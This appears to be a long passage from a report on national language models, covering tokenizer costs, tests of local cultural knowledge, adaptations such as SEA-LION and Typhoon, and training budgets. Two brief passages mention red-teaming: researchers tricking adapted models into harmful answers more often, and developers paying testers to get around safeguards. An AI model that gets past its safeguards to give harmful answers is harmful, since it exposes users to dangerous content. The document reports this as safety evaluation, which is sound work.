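If a company charges $5 per million tokens, processing 1,000 words costs 0.65 cents at a fertility of 1.3 tokens per word. At a fertility of 3.9, it costs three times as much, 1.95 cents. Higher fertility also means that fewer words fit in the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 98,000 words at a fertility of 1.3 and about 33,000 at 3.9. Answers with the same number of words also take about three times as long at the higher fertility, because the model writes one token at a time.

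Those fertilities are illustrative, but measured values cover much of the same range. Somide (2026) found in *The African Language Tax* that the tokenizer behind GPT-5 uses 1.22 tokens per word for English, 1.44 for French and 2.26 for Yoruba. Somide also cites Ovcharov's figure of about 3.1 for Greek and Maltese.

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, can mislead because words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages. One Zulu word can mean as much as several English words, so a high fertility may overstate how many tokens a whole document needs. French often needs more words than English to say the same thing, so its fertility may understate the number. It is safer to count the tokens in translations of a single text. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) did this with 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations, using the tokenizers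 of widely used 2026 models. With GPT-5's tokenizer, French needed 36 percent more tokens than English, while Somide's fertilities would suggest only 18 percent.

These are some of Serval's results, as multiples of the number of tokens in English:

| Language | GPT-5 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 | Gemma 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 1.64 | 1.73 |
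| Hindi | 1.61 | 2.63 | 4.56 | 1.34 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 8.50 | 6.27 | 2.43 | 14.32 |

The median language needed between 1.69 and 2.15 times as many tokens as English, depending on the tokenizer. Script seems to matter more than the number of speakers. Hindi has many times more speakers than Wolof, a West African language, but Wolof uses the Latin alphabet and needs fewer tokens on three of the five tokenizers in the table. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports the same pattern across about 200 languages, with small languages in Latin script doing fairly well and those in other scripts needing far more tokens.

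The surcharge for French is usually tolerable, though it can grow in long sessions. Google doubles the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro's input once a prompt passes 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated a session in which the software resends the whole history at every turn. The French version reached the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the English one. The burden is much heavier for some African languages. Somide found that Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens as English on GPT-5's tokenizer. Bambara written in the N'Ko script needs 8.9 times as many, which leaves it 11 percent of the usable context that English has.

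Prices per token can mislead buyers in any language. The tokenizer shared by Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 split Serval's English text into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers produced 52,000 to 54,000. A ministry comparing suppliers should send each one the same documents and compare the bills.

A country that adapts an existing model usually keeps the model's tokenizer, so a Cambodian team that started from an older Mistral model would need about six times as many tokens for the same text as one that started from Gemma 3. Adding tokens to the vocabulary helps only a little. When Serval added 24,269 French tokens to Qwen3's vocabulary, the token count for French text fell from 1.56 times the English count to 1.43 times.

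Teams that train from scratch can design their own vocabulary, as the Swedish developers of GPT-SW3 did, and they don't need a huge share of local text to do it. Serval trained small tokenizers on proceedings of the European Parliament and varied the proportion of French. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as English, and with 25 percent it needed 1.17 times as many. Raising the share further saved few tokens in French, while English needed steadily more.

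A model for the whole world cannot give every language a quarter of its sample. Its vocabulary also has a fixed size, so a token added for one language takes a place from another. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports this trade-off in a revised design, which overtook GPT-4o's tokenizer in 33 more languages but fell behind it in eight where the earlier design had led, including Greek, Korean, Polish and Swedish. Another version, with a vocabulary more than twice as large, beat GPT-4o's tokenizer in 203 of the 204 languages. Commercial tokenizers are improving too. Somide found that Google's Gemma 4 needs on average 2.38 times as many tokens for African languages as for English, compared with 3.31 times for the original GPT-4's tokenizer.

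Extra tokens may also make a model less accurate, but this is harder to establish. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that ten models tended to answer fewer questions correctly in languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word). Those languages usually have less training text as well, so the tokenizer may not be the cause. The same paper estimates that training costs rise with the square of fertility, so doubling fertility would raise the cost of a $105 million training run to $420 million. This estimate is probably too high. The computation needed for attention, the step in which a model relates tokens to one another, can grow that fast, but Serval notes that attention is only one part of the total computation.

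### Do national models know their own countries better?

In 2025 Chae and colleagues tested ten models in six languages: English, French, Chinese, Korean, Thai and Norwegian. For each language they collected 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions from sources such as naturalisation tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not among the main holidays of the Joseon dynasty. Each model answered the whole set five times. Fifteen native speakers then rated longer answers and stories from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written them.

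OpenAI's GPT-4o got 87.6 percent of the Korean questions right, while HyperClovaX, from the Korean company Naver, got 71.7 percent. In Thai, GPT-4o scored 72.7 percent and the Thai model Typhoon 45.8 percent. The local model scored higher only in Chinese, where Alibaba's Qwen2 got 85.3 percent and GPT-4o 81.7 percent.

GPT-4o was probably much larger than Typhoon, so it is fairer to compare Typhoon with its own base model. Typhoon and AI Sweden's Nordic model were both adapted from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. On Thai questions, the original Llama scored 47.1 percent, slightly more than Typhoon. On Norwegian questions, it scored 62.4 percent, and the Nordic model, which AI Sweden meant to serve the Nordic languages generally, scored 61.4. Norwegian raters gave the Nordic model's answers 1.8 out of 5 for cultural fit and GPT-4o's answers 5. The Nordic model's English score was also lower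 than Llama's, at 83 percent compared with 97, so the adaptation may simply have damaged the model.

Local training appears to have helped HyperClovaX in Korean, though not enough to match the best American model. Two other large models, Mistral's and Alibaba's, scored well behind it on the Korean questions, at 57.2 and 55.9 percent. When the models had to continue a Korean novel, raters gave HyperClovaX 4.7 for cultural fit and GPT-4o 4.3, but with 15 raters spread over six languages, that gap could easily be chance.

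Chae and colleagues also tried to trick the models into giving harmful answers. They succeeded considerably more often with the Thai and Nordic adaptations than with the original Llama 3, which suggests that adapting a model can weaken its safeguards.

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2 date from 2024, and both national and foreign models have since improved a great deal.

### Facts that only local sources record

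The largest recent test, *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026), contains more than 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, many of them from school exams and professional or driving licence tests. It groups the questions by how local the answer is. Some questions, such as those about chemistry, have the same answer everywhere. Some have answers that depend on the country, such as the voting age. Others concern well-documented facts about a place, such as a major historical event. The most local questions concern facts found mainly in local-language sources, such as details about a folk instrument or a minor historical figure.

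All four commercial models in the test beat every open-weight model. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash came first with 79.7 percent, 12.4 points ahead of Gemma 4, the best open-weight model. No open-weight model in the test had more than 70 billion parameters, so the gap to the largest open models may be smaller. Apertus, a publicly funded Swiss model trained from scratch for many languages, scored 38.5 percent in its 70-billion-parameter version, while Llama 3.1 scored 54.5 percent at the same size. Guessing would score 25 percent. Public funding and a multilingual purpose did not make up for Apertus being a weaker model, though the requirement to reply with a single letter may have lowered its score.

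Every model did worse on the most local facts than on well-documented ones. The drop averaged 14.5 percentage points for the commercial models and 14.4 for the open-weight models. GPT-5.5 fell from 86.1 percent to 72.5 percent, but still answered far more of the most local questions correctly than any open-weight model did.

Some facts seem to be missing from all the models. Romanou and colleagues tested each question in both the local language and English to check whether a model failed only because it handled the local language poorly. On 13.6 percent of the questions about particular places, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. The share exceeded 30 percent for a few countries. Among countries with many questions in the test, it was highest for Ghana and Nigeria. Switching to another existing model would not help much there.

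Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best model overall, but at least one other model did better in 36 of the 91 languages, although the difference was statistically clear in only eight. A government choosing a foreign model therefore has reason to test it in the country's own language before relying on a world ranking.

Chen and colleagues used a smaller but harder test, with 1,064 questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote from local sources. Models had to supply a short answer instead of picking one from a list. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 68.7 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 55.6, while the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 50.8. A model's score could vary widely between languages. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 68.9 in French but 16.9 in Thai. The researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions, which helps explain why models trained mostly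 on English do poorly on them.

The models' fluency makes these gaps hard to notice. Most models were right only 20 to 50 percent of the time when their stated confidence was above 90 percent. Web search raised the scores of two models by four or five points but did not help a third model, perhaps because search engines index local sources poorly.

Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of whether local training helps. They gave the French questions to CroissantLLM, a small model trained largely on French, and to a Qwen3 model of similar size. CroissantLLM scored 13.1 percent and Qwen3 scored 3.6 percent, but the French set has only 84 questions, so the scores amount to 11 correct answers against 3. The researchers call the comparison trend evidence, not a controlled experiment.

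A larger French test had more mixed results. *CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open-weight models of up to 30 billion parameters on 3,132 questions about the regions of France. Luciole, a 23-billion-parameter model from the OpenLLM France project, came first with 75.6 percent, while CroissantLLM did no better than guessing. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 72.8 percent, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter version of Luciole at 70.8 percent, so much of the larger Luciole's lead may come from its size. OpenLLM France also supported the research, so an independent repeat would be useful.

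Much stronger models easily beat Luciole. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.2 percent, though it may have been helped by the fact that an earlier Gemini model wrote the questions. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 had no such advantage and still scored 85.4 percent. A French developer can apparently build the best small model for questions about Brittany or Alsace, but a much stronger foreign model will still answer more of them correctly.

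### When weak language skills hide knowledge

A low score in Nepali can mean that a model lacks facts about Nepal, or that it has the facts but reads Nepali badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the two for 13 languages and about 80 models. They asked general and cultural questions in both English and the local language, then estimated an ability θ for each model in each condition and a difficulty b for each question. In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is

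P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

so a model has an even chance when its ability equals the question's difficulty. The general questions show how much ability the model loses when it switches from English to the local language. Subtracting that change from the change on cultural questions gives the knowledge gap:

knowledge gap = (θ local − θ English, cultural) − (θ local − θ English, general)

For Telugu and Nepali, the average change was −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on cultural ones, a knowledge gap of +0.95. If a model answers a question correctly half the time in English, asking the same question in Telugu or Nepali lowers the chance of a correct answer to about 23 percent if the subject is general and about 43 percent if it is the local culture.

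The knowledge gap was positive in 98 percent of model-language combinations. Models seem to find local facts more easily through the local language, but poor command of the language often cancels the benefit. INCLUDE-2.0 supports this with results on questions about particular places. The four commercial models it tested did 4.3 to 9.7 points better in the local language than in English, while 18 of the 20 open-weight models did better in English. Translation may explain part of the effect, since an English version can lose a clue in a local name. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers remove poor translations, which should limit the problem.

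If they are right, a country can get more out of a model just by improving the model's command of the country's language. Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic fit this account, since all five did better on cultural questions in their own language than in English. The average general model did so only in Polish, and by a much smaller margin. The knowledge gap widened for Greek and Polish but shrank slightly for Persian and Arabic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Persian and Arabic adaptations mainly improved language and added little knowledge. The measure doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it compares the same questions in two languages, and a model that learned a new fact and could state it in both would show no change.

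### What Thai training added

ThaiLLM allows a closer look at the effect of local data. Its 8-billion-parameter version is Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with continued pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) turned this model into an assistant in about two days on eight GPUs. They first fine-tuned it on 340,000 examples, 40,000 of them in Thai. Then they had it write its own answers and trained it to match a larger Qwen3 model's probabilities for each next token.

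On tests written in Thai, the resulting model averaged 71.2, against 66.7 for Alibaba's own Qwen3-8B assistant. It was better at Thai conversation and scored 67.1, against 63.7, on a set of Thai exam and local-knowledge questions, but it followed Thai instructions less reliably. It also scored lower on an English mathematics test, with 71.6 percent against 81.2, and on programming, with 33.5 against 63.4. The Thai text may not explain all of these differences, because Alibaba's fine-tuning was also different and probably far more extensive. A ministry that wants both good Thai and good code would have to weigh the gains in Thai against the losses in programming.

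In another experiment, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai repeated the fine-tuning on a smaller Qwen3 model without the 40,000 Thai examples. The model's score for Thai chat fell from 5.7 to 4.4 out of 10, and its score for naturally mixing Thai and English fell from 65.4 to 34.4. Its score on Thai exam and local-knowledge questions didn't fall. A modest amount of Thai in fine-tuning therefore greatly improved fluency but added no measurable knowledge. Knowledge more likely comes from the long pretraining on Thai text.

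The choice of base model may matter more than extra training in the local language. *OpenThai2.0*, a 27-billion-parameter Thai model, scored 84.2 percent on Thai national exams, according to its developers. Qwen3.8, the foreign model it was built on, scored 82.0 without the extra Thai training. Two other Thai models scored 74.2 and 66.0. They were older or smaller, so the comparison is loose, but the two-point gain from local training seems modest beside the gains from starting with a better model.

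Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai also trained a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters to answer questions about Thai law. They gave it tools to search and read a collection of legal documents and rewarded it for correct answers. It scored 78.0 percent on a legal test, while GPT-5 with comparable tools scored 75.3. That lead is about eight answers on a test of about 300 questions, and the small model had been trained on questions from the same collection. On this test, access to the right Thai documents mattered more than general ability. GPT-5 scored only 28.8 percent without tools and 38.1 percent with its built-in web search.

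### Fluency, knowledge and values

The case for local data is strongest for fluency. The Thai examples improved fluency quickly and with few resources, and the five adapted models that Zhang and colleagues tested all improved in the languages they were adapted for. Local knowledge is harder to add and seems to require a lot of pretraining text or a good collection of documents to search. Chae and colleagues found no measurable gain in local knowledge from some adaptations, including the early Thai and Nordic ones.

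There is less evidence on values, because most of these tests measure factual knowledge. Chen and colleagues note that a model may have the relevant facts and still apply them inappropriately. Training a model on local text does not guarantee that it will reflect local values. Chae and colleagues cite work by Naous and others, who found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic.

Fine-tuning has a more direct effect on what a model recommends or refuses, and national projects often borrow heavily from abroad at this stage. For the Thai examples in Typhoon-S, the developers translated some questions from English-speaking users because they had no public collection of real Thai ones. A large Qwen3 model from Alibaba generated the answers. The resulting assistant is better at Thai, but it may well have learned Alibaba's judgements about what a good answer is.

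More data would not settle every dispute about values. The Taiwanese model described earlier gave 1 October, China's National Day, as Taiwan's, and more Taiwanese text would make that mistake less likely. But people within a country disagree about its history and politics, and someone has to decide how the model should answer. A government can fine-tune a foreign open-weight model to follow such a decision, so these disagreements are not a reason to train one from scratch.

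### A national model, or better data in every model

If the problem is missing text, a government could publish it and let every developer use it. The Mangosteen team released its cleaned Thai collection this way. Frontier models already lead on most local knowledge, and good Thai or Yoruba text would improve both them and any national model. Citizens who use ChatGPT regardless of what their government builds would benefit too.

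There are some good objections to relying on foreign companies. A foreign company decides for itself what to train on, and may see little profit in a language with few paying customers. It may also leave its tokenizer unchanged, however much text a ministry publishes. Some text is confidential or under copyright, and its owners might lend it to a public project but not publish it. Mangosteen includes only public-domain and openly licensed text for now, while Thailand's National Data Bank can draw on donated text. A country may also want a small model that runs cheaply on its own machines, and Luciole and the Thai adaptations did best at small sizes.

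None of these objections means that every country must pretrain its own model. Developers can address most of them by continuing to pretrain a strong open-weight model, as long as they check that this has not damaged its other abilities. Training from scratch has a clear linguistic advantage mainly where every available tokenizer handles the script badly, and even then developers need enough text to train on. The models missed many local facts about Ghana and Nigeria in either language, and a national model trained on the same text would probably miss them too.

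## How a small country trains a model, and what it costs

A government that wants a model that is accurate about its laws and writes its language well has four main options. It can give a purchased model search access to national documents, fine-tune an open-weight model, continue pretraining one on local text, or train a new model from scratch. Control and cost both rise in that order. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare these options in *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Several of them worked on Singapore's SEA-LION or Switzerland's Apertus, so they have first-hand experience of the difficulties but are hardly neutral about whether such projects are worthwhile.

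### Searching documents with a bought model

In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages. Its parameters do not change, so the government needs a clean, searchable archive but no training run. When a law changes, staff only have to replace the document. SkillsFuture Singapore, a government agency for adult training, analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. According to Lu and colleagues, the agency keeps the cases in a private database, and the model's supplier does not see citizens' information.

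The answers depend heavily on the search. If it misses the right passage, the model may rely on what it learned in pretraining, which could be another country's law. On the Thai legal test described earlier, GPT-5 scored about twice as high with good document tools as with its ordinary web search. Retrieval also doesn't fix a model's clumsy Thai or prevent a supplier from withdrawing a model it hosts.

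### Fine-tuning

The SEA-LION team fine-tuned the third version of its models on 16.8 million pairs of requests and answers. Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) report in *SEA-LION* that this stage and the later adjustments to the models' answers took a total of 1,024 GPU hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,350 for a 9-billion-parameter one. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so eight chips could finish the work in about five days for the smaller model and seven for the larger.

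Good fine-tuning examples are harder to get than chips. Two foreign models, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, generated the 5 million pairs in Southeast Asian languages, out of 7.3 million in the second round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also adds little local knowledge and can weaken a model's safeguards, as the Thai and Nordic models showed.

### Continued pretraining, and what a model forgets

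A team that wants to add knowledge to a model usually has to continue its pretraining, often on tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. This changes the same parameters that store the model's earlier abilities. If the new text contains no mathematics, for example, nothing in the training preserves the model's mathematical ability, and it can decline. Researchers call this loss catastrophic forgetting.

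The usual protection is to mix in text like the original training data. *Sailor* (2024), another family of Southeast Asian models, combined 140 billion regional tokens with 60 billion tokens of this "replay" text. The SEA-LION team tested mixtures in trials of 10 billion tokens each, then settled on 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent computer code, for a total of 200 billion tokens.

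Even so, the model lost some of its abilities. The team started from a version of Llama 3.1 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. That version scored 77.0 on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows specific English instructions. Continued pretraining lowered the score to about 59, judging by the figures in Ng and colleagues. A first round of fine-tuning, mostly on English reasoning, mathematics and code, raised it only to 62.9, and a second round with regional languages raised it to 78.8.

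The team then used model merging, which combines the parameters of several models descended from the same original. It merged in the original Llama and other models in the same family to recover more of what the model had lost in training. The finished model scored 80.4 on IFEval and averaged 61.8 on the team's tests of Southeast Asian languages, compared with 41.5 for the original Llama. Forgetting can therefore be repaired, but here it took two rounds of fine-tuning, three merges and another round of training on people's preferences.

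Newer versions cost much less to train. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes two models that AI Singapore, the national AI programme, adapted from Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The larger has 120 billion parameters. Its continued pretraining on 33.5 billion tokens took 32 GPUs less than eight days, or about 6,000 GPU hours. After fine-tuning, its score rose from 5.0 to 31.4 in Burmese, from 21.8 to 56.4 in Tamil and from 56.6 to 68.7 in Thai.

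These gains do not all come from the regional text. In the final stage, a much larger Nvidia model (550 billion parameters) graded the SEA-LION models' answers token by token, and the team then merged the resulting models with Nvidia's own. The team did not report how much each step contributed.

The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, improved on average over the Nvidia model it started from, but a ministry that looked only at the average would miss that it got worse at some things. Its score fell from 88.1 to 80.3 for following instructions in Indonesian, and from 57.7 to 53.8 for knowledge questions in Thai.

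Continued pretraining also doesn't fix the tokenizer's problems. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, Nvidia's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. The team kept Nvidia's tokenizer because replacing it would have meant changing the parts of the model that convert tokens into numbers and back. The team warns that adding more Tamil text may bring diminishing returns while the model splits Tamil into so many pieces.

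### Building the tests

When the SEA-LION team began, it had no good way to measure what its models had learned or forgotten. Lu and colleagues say there were no high-quality tests for Lao or Khmer, or for longer conversations in Malay and Tagalog. AI Singapore therefore built a collection of tests called SEA-HELM. The first paper on it, *SEA-HELM* (2025), reports scores for Indonesian, Vietnamese, Thai, Tamil and Filipino. AI Singapore has since added Malay and Burmese.

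Native speakers help plan and write each test, and where possible they write new questions instead of translating existing ones. Linguists worked with native speakers on one test that checks grammar in detail. In another, written with Filipinos, models must respond suitably to everyday situations in the Philippines. Models used to choose a response from a list, but now they write their own, and another language model grades it.

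Scores are adjusted for guessing, so a model that does no better than chance gets zero. Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter model scored zero on Burmese culture, and the SEA-LION version scored 37.7. AI Singapore now runs each model eight times and averages the results to reduce the effect of luck.

SEA-HELM has two weaknesses. The organisation that builds SEA-LION also writes SEA-HELM, the main benchmark used to test it, although the public leaderboard includes competing models. The benchmark's seven languages also still do not include Lao or Khmer, which SEA-LION is supposed to support, so there is much less evidence for the team's claims about those two languages.

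### Apertus, a model trained from scratch

Apertus is the clearest example of a small country training a large model from scratch, because its developers published almost everything. It comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, led by the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The project began because Switzerland had a new public supercomputer, Alps, with nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips, and researchers wanted to know whether it could train a model at this scale. The technical report, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists about 100 people, including advisers.

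The Swiss team released two models in September 2025, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, both trained on 15 trillion tokens. The text came from 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of it was not in English. Most of those languages appear only in small amounts, because the team roughly kept their proportions on the web. Fine-tuning covered 149 languages, including Romansh, one of Switzerland's four official languages.

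The Swiss team took unusual care over whose text it used. Website owners can put instructions for automated collectors in a file called robots.txt, and since 2023 many have used it to refuse AI companies. Other developers who respect these refusals usually check only when they collect text, so text gathered in 2015 stays in the data even if the owner refuses later. The Swiss team took the largest sites' robots.txt files from January 2025 and applied them to everything gathered since 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages.

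That is a small sacrifice, but the rule counts owners as consenting unless they object. If the team could not find a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site's text as usable. The Dutch project GPT-NL is stricter and seeks licences from publishers.

The developers also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. During pretraining, they excluded about 2 percent of tokens from the loss calculation, which leaves gaps in any passage the model might otherwise memorize. To test this, they inserted passages from old books into the data, some of them 128 times, and found that the model did not reproduce them word for word.

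Most open-weight models come without their training data. The Apertus team released the weights, the training code, intermediate versions of the model, the tests, and the programs needed to rebuild the dataset. Outside researchers can therefore check what went into the model, and other countries can reuse any part of the release.

The team trained the model from scratch but still used some foreign components. The tokenizer came from the French company Mistral, with minor changes. To shape answers on controversial subjects, the team wrote a charter of 11 principles that draws on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus. A Qwen model from Alibaba then scored possible answers by how well they followed the charter. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, support for the principles averaged 97 percent among those who passed an attention check and took a side. But the principles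 include accuracy and preventing harm, which few people in any country would oppose.

The results are good for a fully open model but mostly behind the best open-weight models of the same period. Before fine-tuning, the 70-billion-parameter version averaged 67.5 percent on tests of general language understanding, while Llama 3.1 of the same size averaged 67.3. After fine-tuning, the gap to Meta's newer Llama 3.3 was large in several subjects:

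| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Regional knowledge in 44 languages | 58.2 | 71.9 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 |
| Mathematics and programming (average) | 54.4 | 74.3 |

The result in the second row counts most against the claim that a national model knows its own country better. The weakness in mathematics is easier to explain, since the team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that improves such skills in most other models. Apertus is still useful where control matters more than scores. The canton of Ticino, for example, has adapted it to translate confidential documents.

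Hernández-Cano and colleagues also report what went wrong. Late in training, they switched to 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. Speed rose by 26 percent, but after about 300 billion tokens the model's errors jumped, and the team had to go back to an earlier copy. If this was the 70-billion-parameter model, the abandoned work took roughly 90,000 GPU hours at the speeds they report. The larger model also improved less than they expected at the end, perhaps because they had made its training adjustments too small. Their schedule left no time to test other settings at full scale. A country training its first large model has to guess at settings that a company with several attempts behind it would know more about.

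### The cost of a training run

A simple rule gives the amount of computation a training run needs:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For Apertus, the rule gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

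The team's own more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24. The run took about 6 million GPU hours.

In 2024, the SEA-LION team continued the pretraining of a Llama model that also had 70 billion parameters, but on 200 billion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 200 billion = 8.4 × 10^22 operations

That is 75 times less computation. Lu and colleagues list 76,160 GPU hours for it, including fine-tuning, roughly 80 times fewer than for Apertus.

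They also report that training Olmo 3.1, a fully open American model, took 1.376 million GPU hours and cost about $2.75 million, or $2 per GPU hour. At that rate, training Apertus would have cost about $12 million, and training the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION about $152,000.

For models with a mixture-of-experts design, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the rule should count only those active parameters. South Korea's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses 33 billion at a time, so it needed less computation than Apertus. The table applies the same price to all of these models.

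| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | GPU hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B, from scratch | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | about 6 million | $12 million |
| A.X K1, from scratch | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.8–2.7 million | $3.6–5.4 million |
| SEA-LION v3 70B, continued | 70 billion | 200 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 76,160 | $152,000 |
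| SEA-LION v4.8 120B, continued | 12 billion | 33.5 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | about 6,000 | $12,000 |

The hours for A.X K1 are a range because CNAS reports that its developers used between 1,024 and 1,536 chips over about 73 days. The last row leaves out fine-tuning, which probably took about 2,700 more GPU hours.

All these figures cover only the final run. The Apertus total leaves out time lost to failures and early technical problems. The team thinks a repeat, with normal interruptions, would take 4,096 chips about 90 days, or 8.8 million GPU hours, at a cost of nearly $18 million. Before a final run, developers also train many small models to choose the settings and the mixture of text. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that total computation for a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For Apertus, that would mean $14 million to $48 million, excluding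 salaries.

### Could Brazil or Mexico afford it?

Switzerland already had a supercomputer. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) examines what Brazil or Mexico would pay if it had to buy the chips. The target is a model good enough for schools, legal work and public administration, not a frontier model. The paper uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, as its guide.

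They compared two Nvidia chips, the H100 at $33,000 and the older A100 at $12,000, and two training periods, 90 and 150 days. A longer period needs fewer chips. They added 30 percent for the rest of the equipment and assumed that the chips would run at 55 percent of their maximum speed.

With H100s, the total came to $8–14 million, and with A100s to $19–32 million. The A100 is older and cheaper to buy, but on the study's assumptions it is more than six times slower, so training with it costs more overall. Electricity cost less than $400,000 in every case. All the totals were below the $52 million that the study set as a realistic limit, based on the first-year spending of a Mexican programme to extend internet access. The study concludes that a country can save some money by training for longer, since a 150-day run needs 40 percent fewer chips than a 90-day run.

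The estimates for the H100 look too low. The study's formula implies about 750,000 GPU hours, but DeepSeek reported 2.79 million on a similar chip for the model that the study copies. If a Mexican team needed as many hours as DeepSeek did, it would have to buy about 1,290 H100s to finish in 90 days. At the study's prices, those chips would cost $55 million, just over the study's limit. If the team took 150 days, it would need fewer chips, and they would cost about $33 million.

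Part of the difference arises because the study assumes that the H100 uses 8-bit numbers throughout, which roughly doubles its speed. DeepSeek made this work, but the Swiss team tried it and gave up. The figures for Brazil also seem to contain a mistake. Malagon and colleagues say they added a 16 percent import duty there, yet their totals for Brazil and Mexico are almost the same.

The study counts only hardware and electricity. It leaves out staff, data, failed experiments, fine-tuning, safety work and the cost of offering the model to the public. On the other hand, a government that buys chips still has them when training ends, and can use them to run the model or train the next one. The study's main conclusion, that a middle-income country could pay for one training run, is probably right, but $8 million is not a safe figure for a budget.

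### Costs after training

Singapore's spending suggests that chips can be a small part of the cost of a national model. At $2 per chip-hour, training SEA-LION's 70-billion-parameter model would cost about 0.3 percent of the programme's budget of roughly $52 million. That budget covers several versions and years of work, but the other versions that built on existing models were not vastly more expensive to train. Most of the money has probably gone on people, data and other expenses besides chips.

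Few people have trained a large model, and private companies pay them extremely well. Lu and colleagues warn that losing one lead designer can delay a project by months or years. For example, 50 specialists at $120,000 each would cost $6 million a year. Two years of their salaries, $12 million, would match the cost of Apertus's final training run.

**Data.** The SEA-LION team had to send people out to do interviews because material on subjects such as rural farming and the lives of migrant workers was not online. Copyright owners raised their prices after well-known lawsuits against AI companies. Machine-written text was cheaper, but people had to check it.

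To make a model safe, developers have to write examples of dangerous requests in each language, train the model to refuse them, and pay people to try to get around its safeguards before release. This work matters even more when the model gives official advice. New York City spent over $600,000 on a chatbot for legal questions, then shut it down because its answers were unreliable.

**Running the service.** A finished model costs money for as long as people use it. One server with eight GPUs, running all year at $2 per GPU hour, costs about $140,000. That is nearly the cost of training the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION, and a service for a whole country would need many such servers. For the fourth version, the SEA-LION team cut its largest model from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region said they could not afford to run bigger ones.

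Commercial developers replace their models within months to about a year. A government can move more slowly, but its users will leave if the national model falls too far behind. Teams that build on other people's models can catch up cheaply by switching to a better base, while a team that trains from scratch must pay for the whole training run again. In less than three years, SEA-LION has moved from its own first model to bases from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia. According to *OpenSeal* (2026), its fourth version alone involved about 500 billion tokens of continued pretraining on a Gemma model and 100 billion on a Qwen model.

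### How many countries train from scratch

Despite the cost, more governments are choosing to train models from scratch. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 such projects, a third of the roughly 63 model projects in its index. In an August analysis, it put the share at about 40 percent but did not explain the difference. CNAS attributes the growth to fear that foreign suppliers could cut off access.

These models are small compared with the leading open-weight models. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Even A.X K1 is less than a fifth the size of Kimi K3.

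A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability. On tests of cultural knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Switzerland's Apertus averaged 61.5 and the 8-billion-parameter version 58.6, while Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 67.7. More parameters would not have helped Switzerland much without better training, and its team needs practice as well as chips to train better models.

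## Using national models to build an industry: South Korea and India

Paying for a mediocre model may still give a country engineers who can build a better one, and much of the economic case for national models rests on this possibility. South Korea and India are both testing it. South Korea makes a few companies compete for public computing power and eliminates the losers, while India shares computing power among many teams.

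### The economic argument

Training a large model teaches people things that published papers tend to leave out, such as how to recognise a failing run before it wastes a month. When these people change jobs or start companies, other companies benefit from experience they did not pay for. The first employer cannot recover that benefit, so private companies probably do less of this work than would be good for the country. Economists often use this argument to justify research subsidies.

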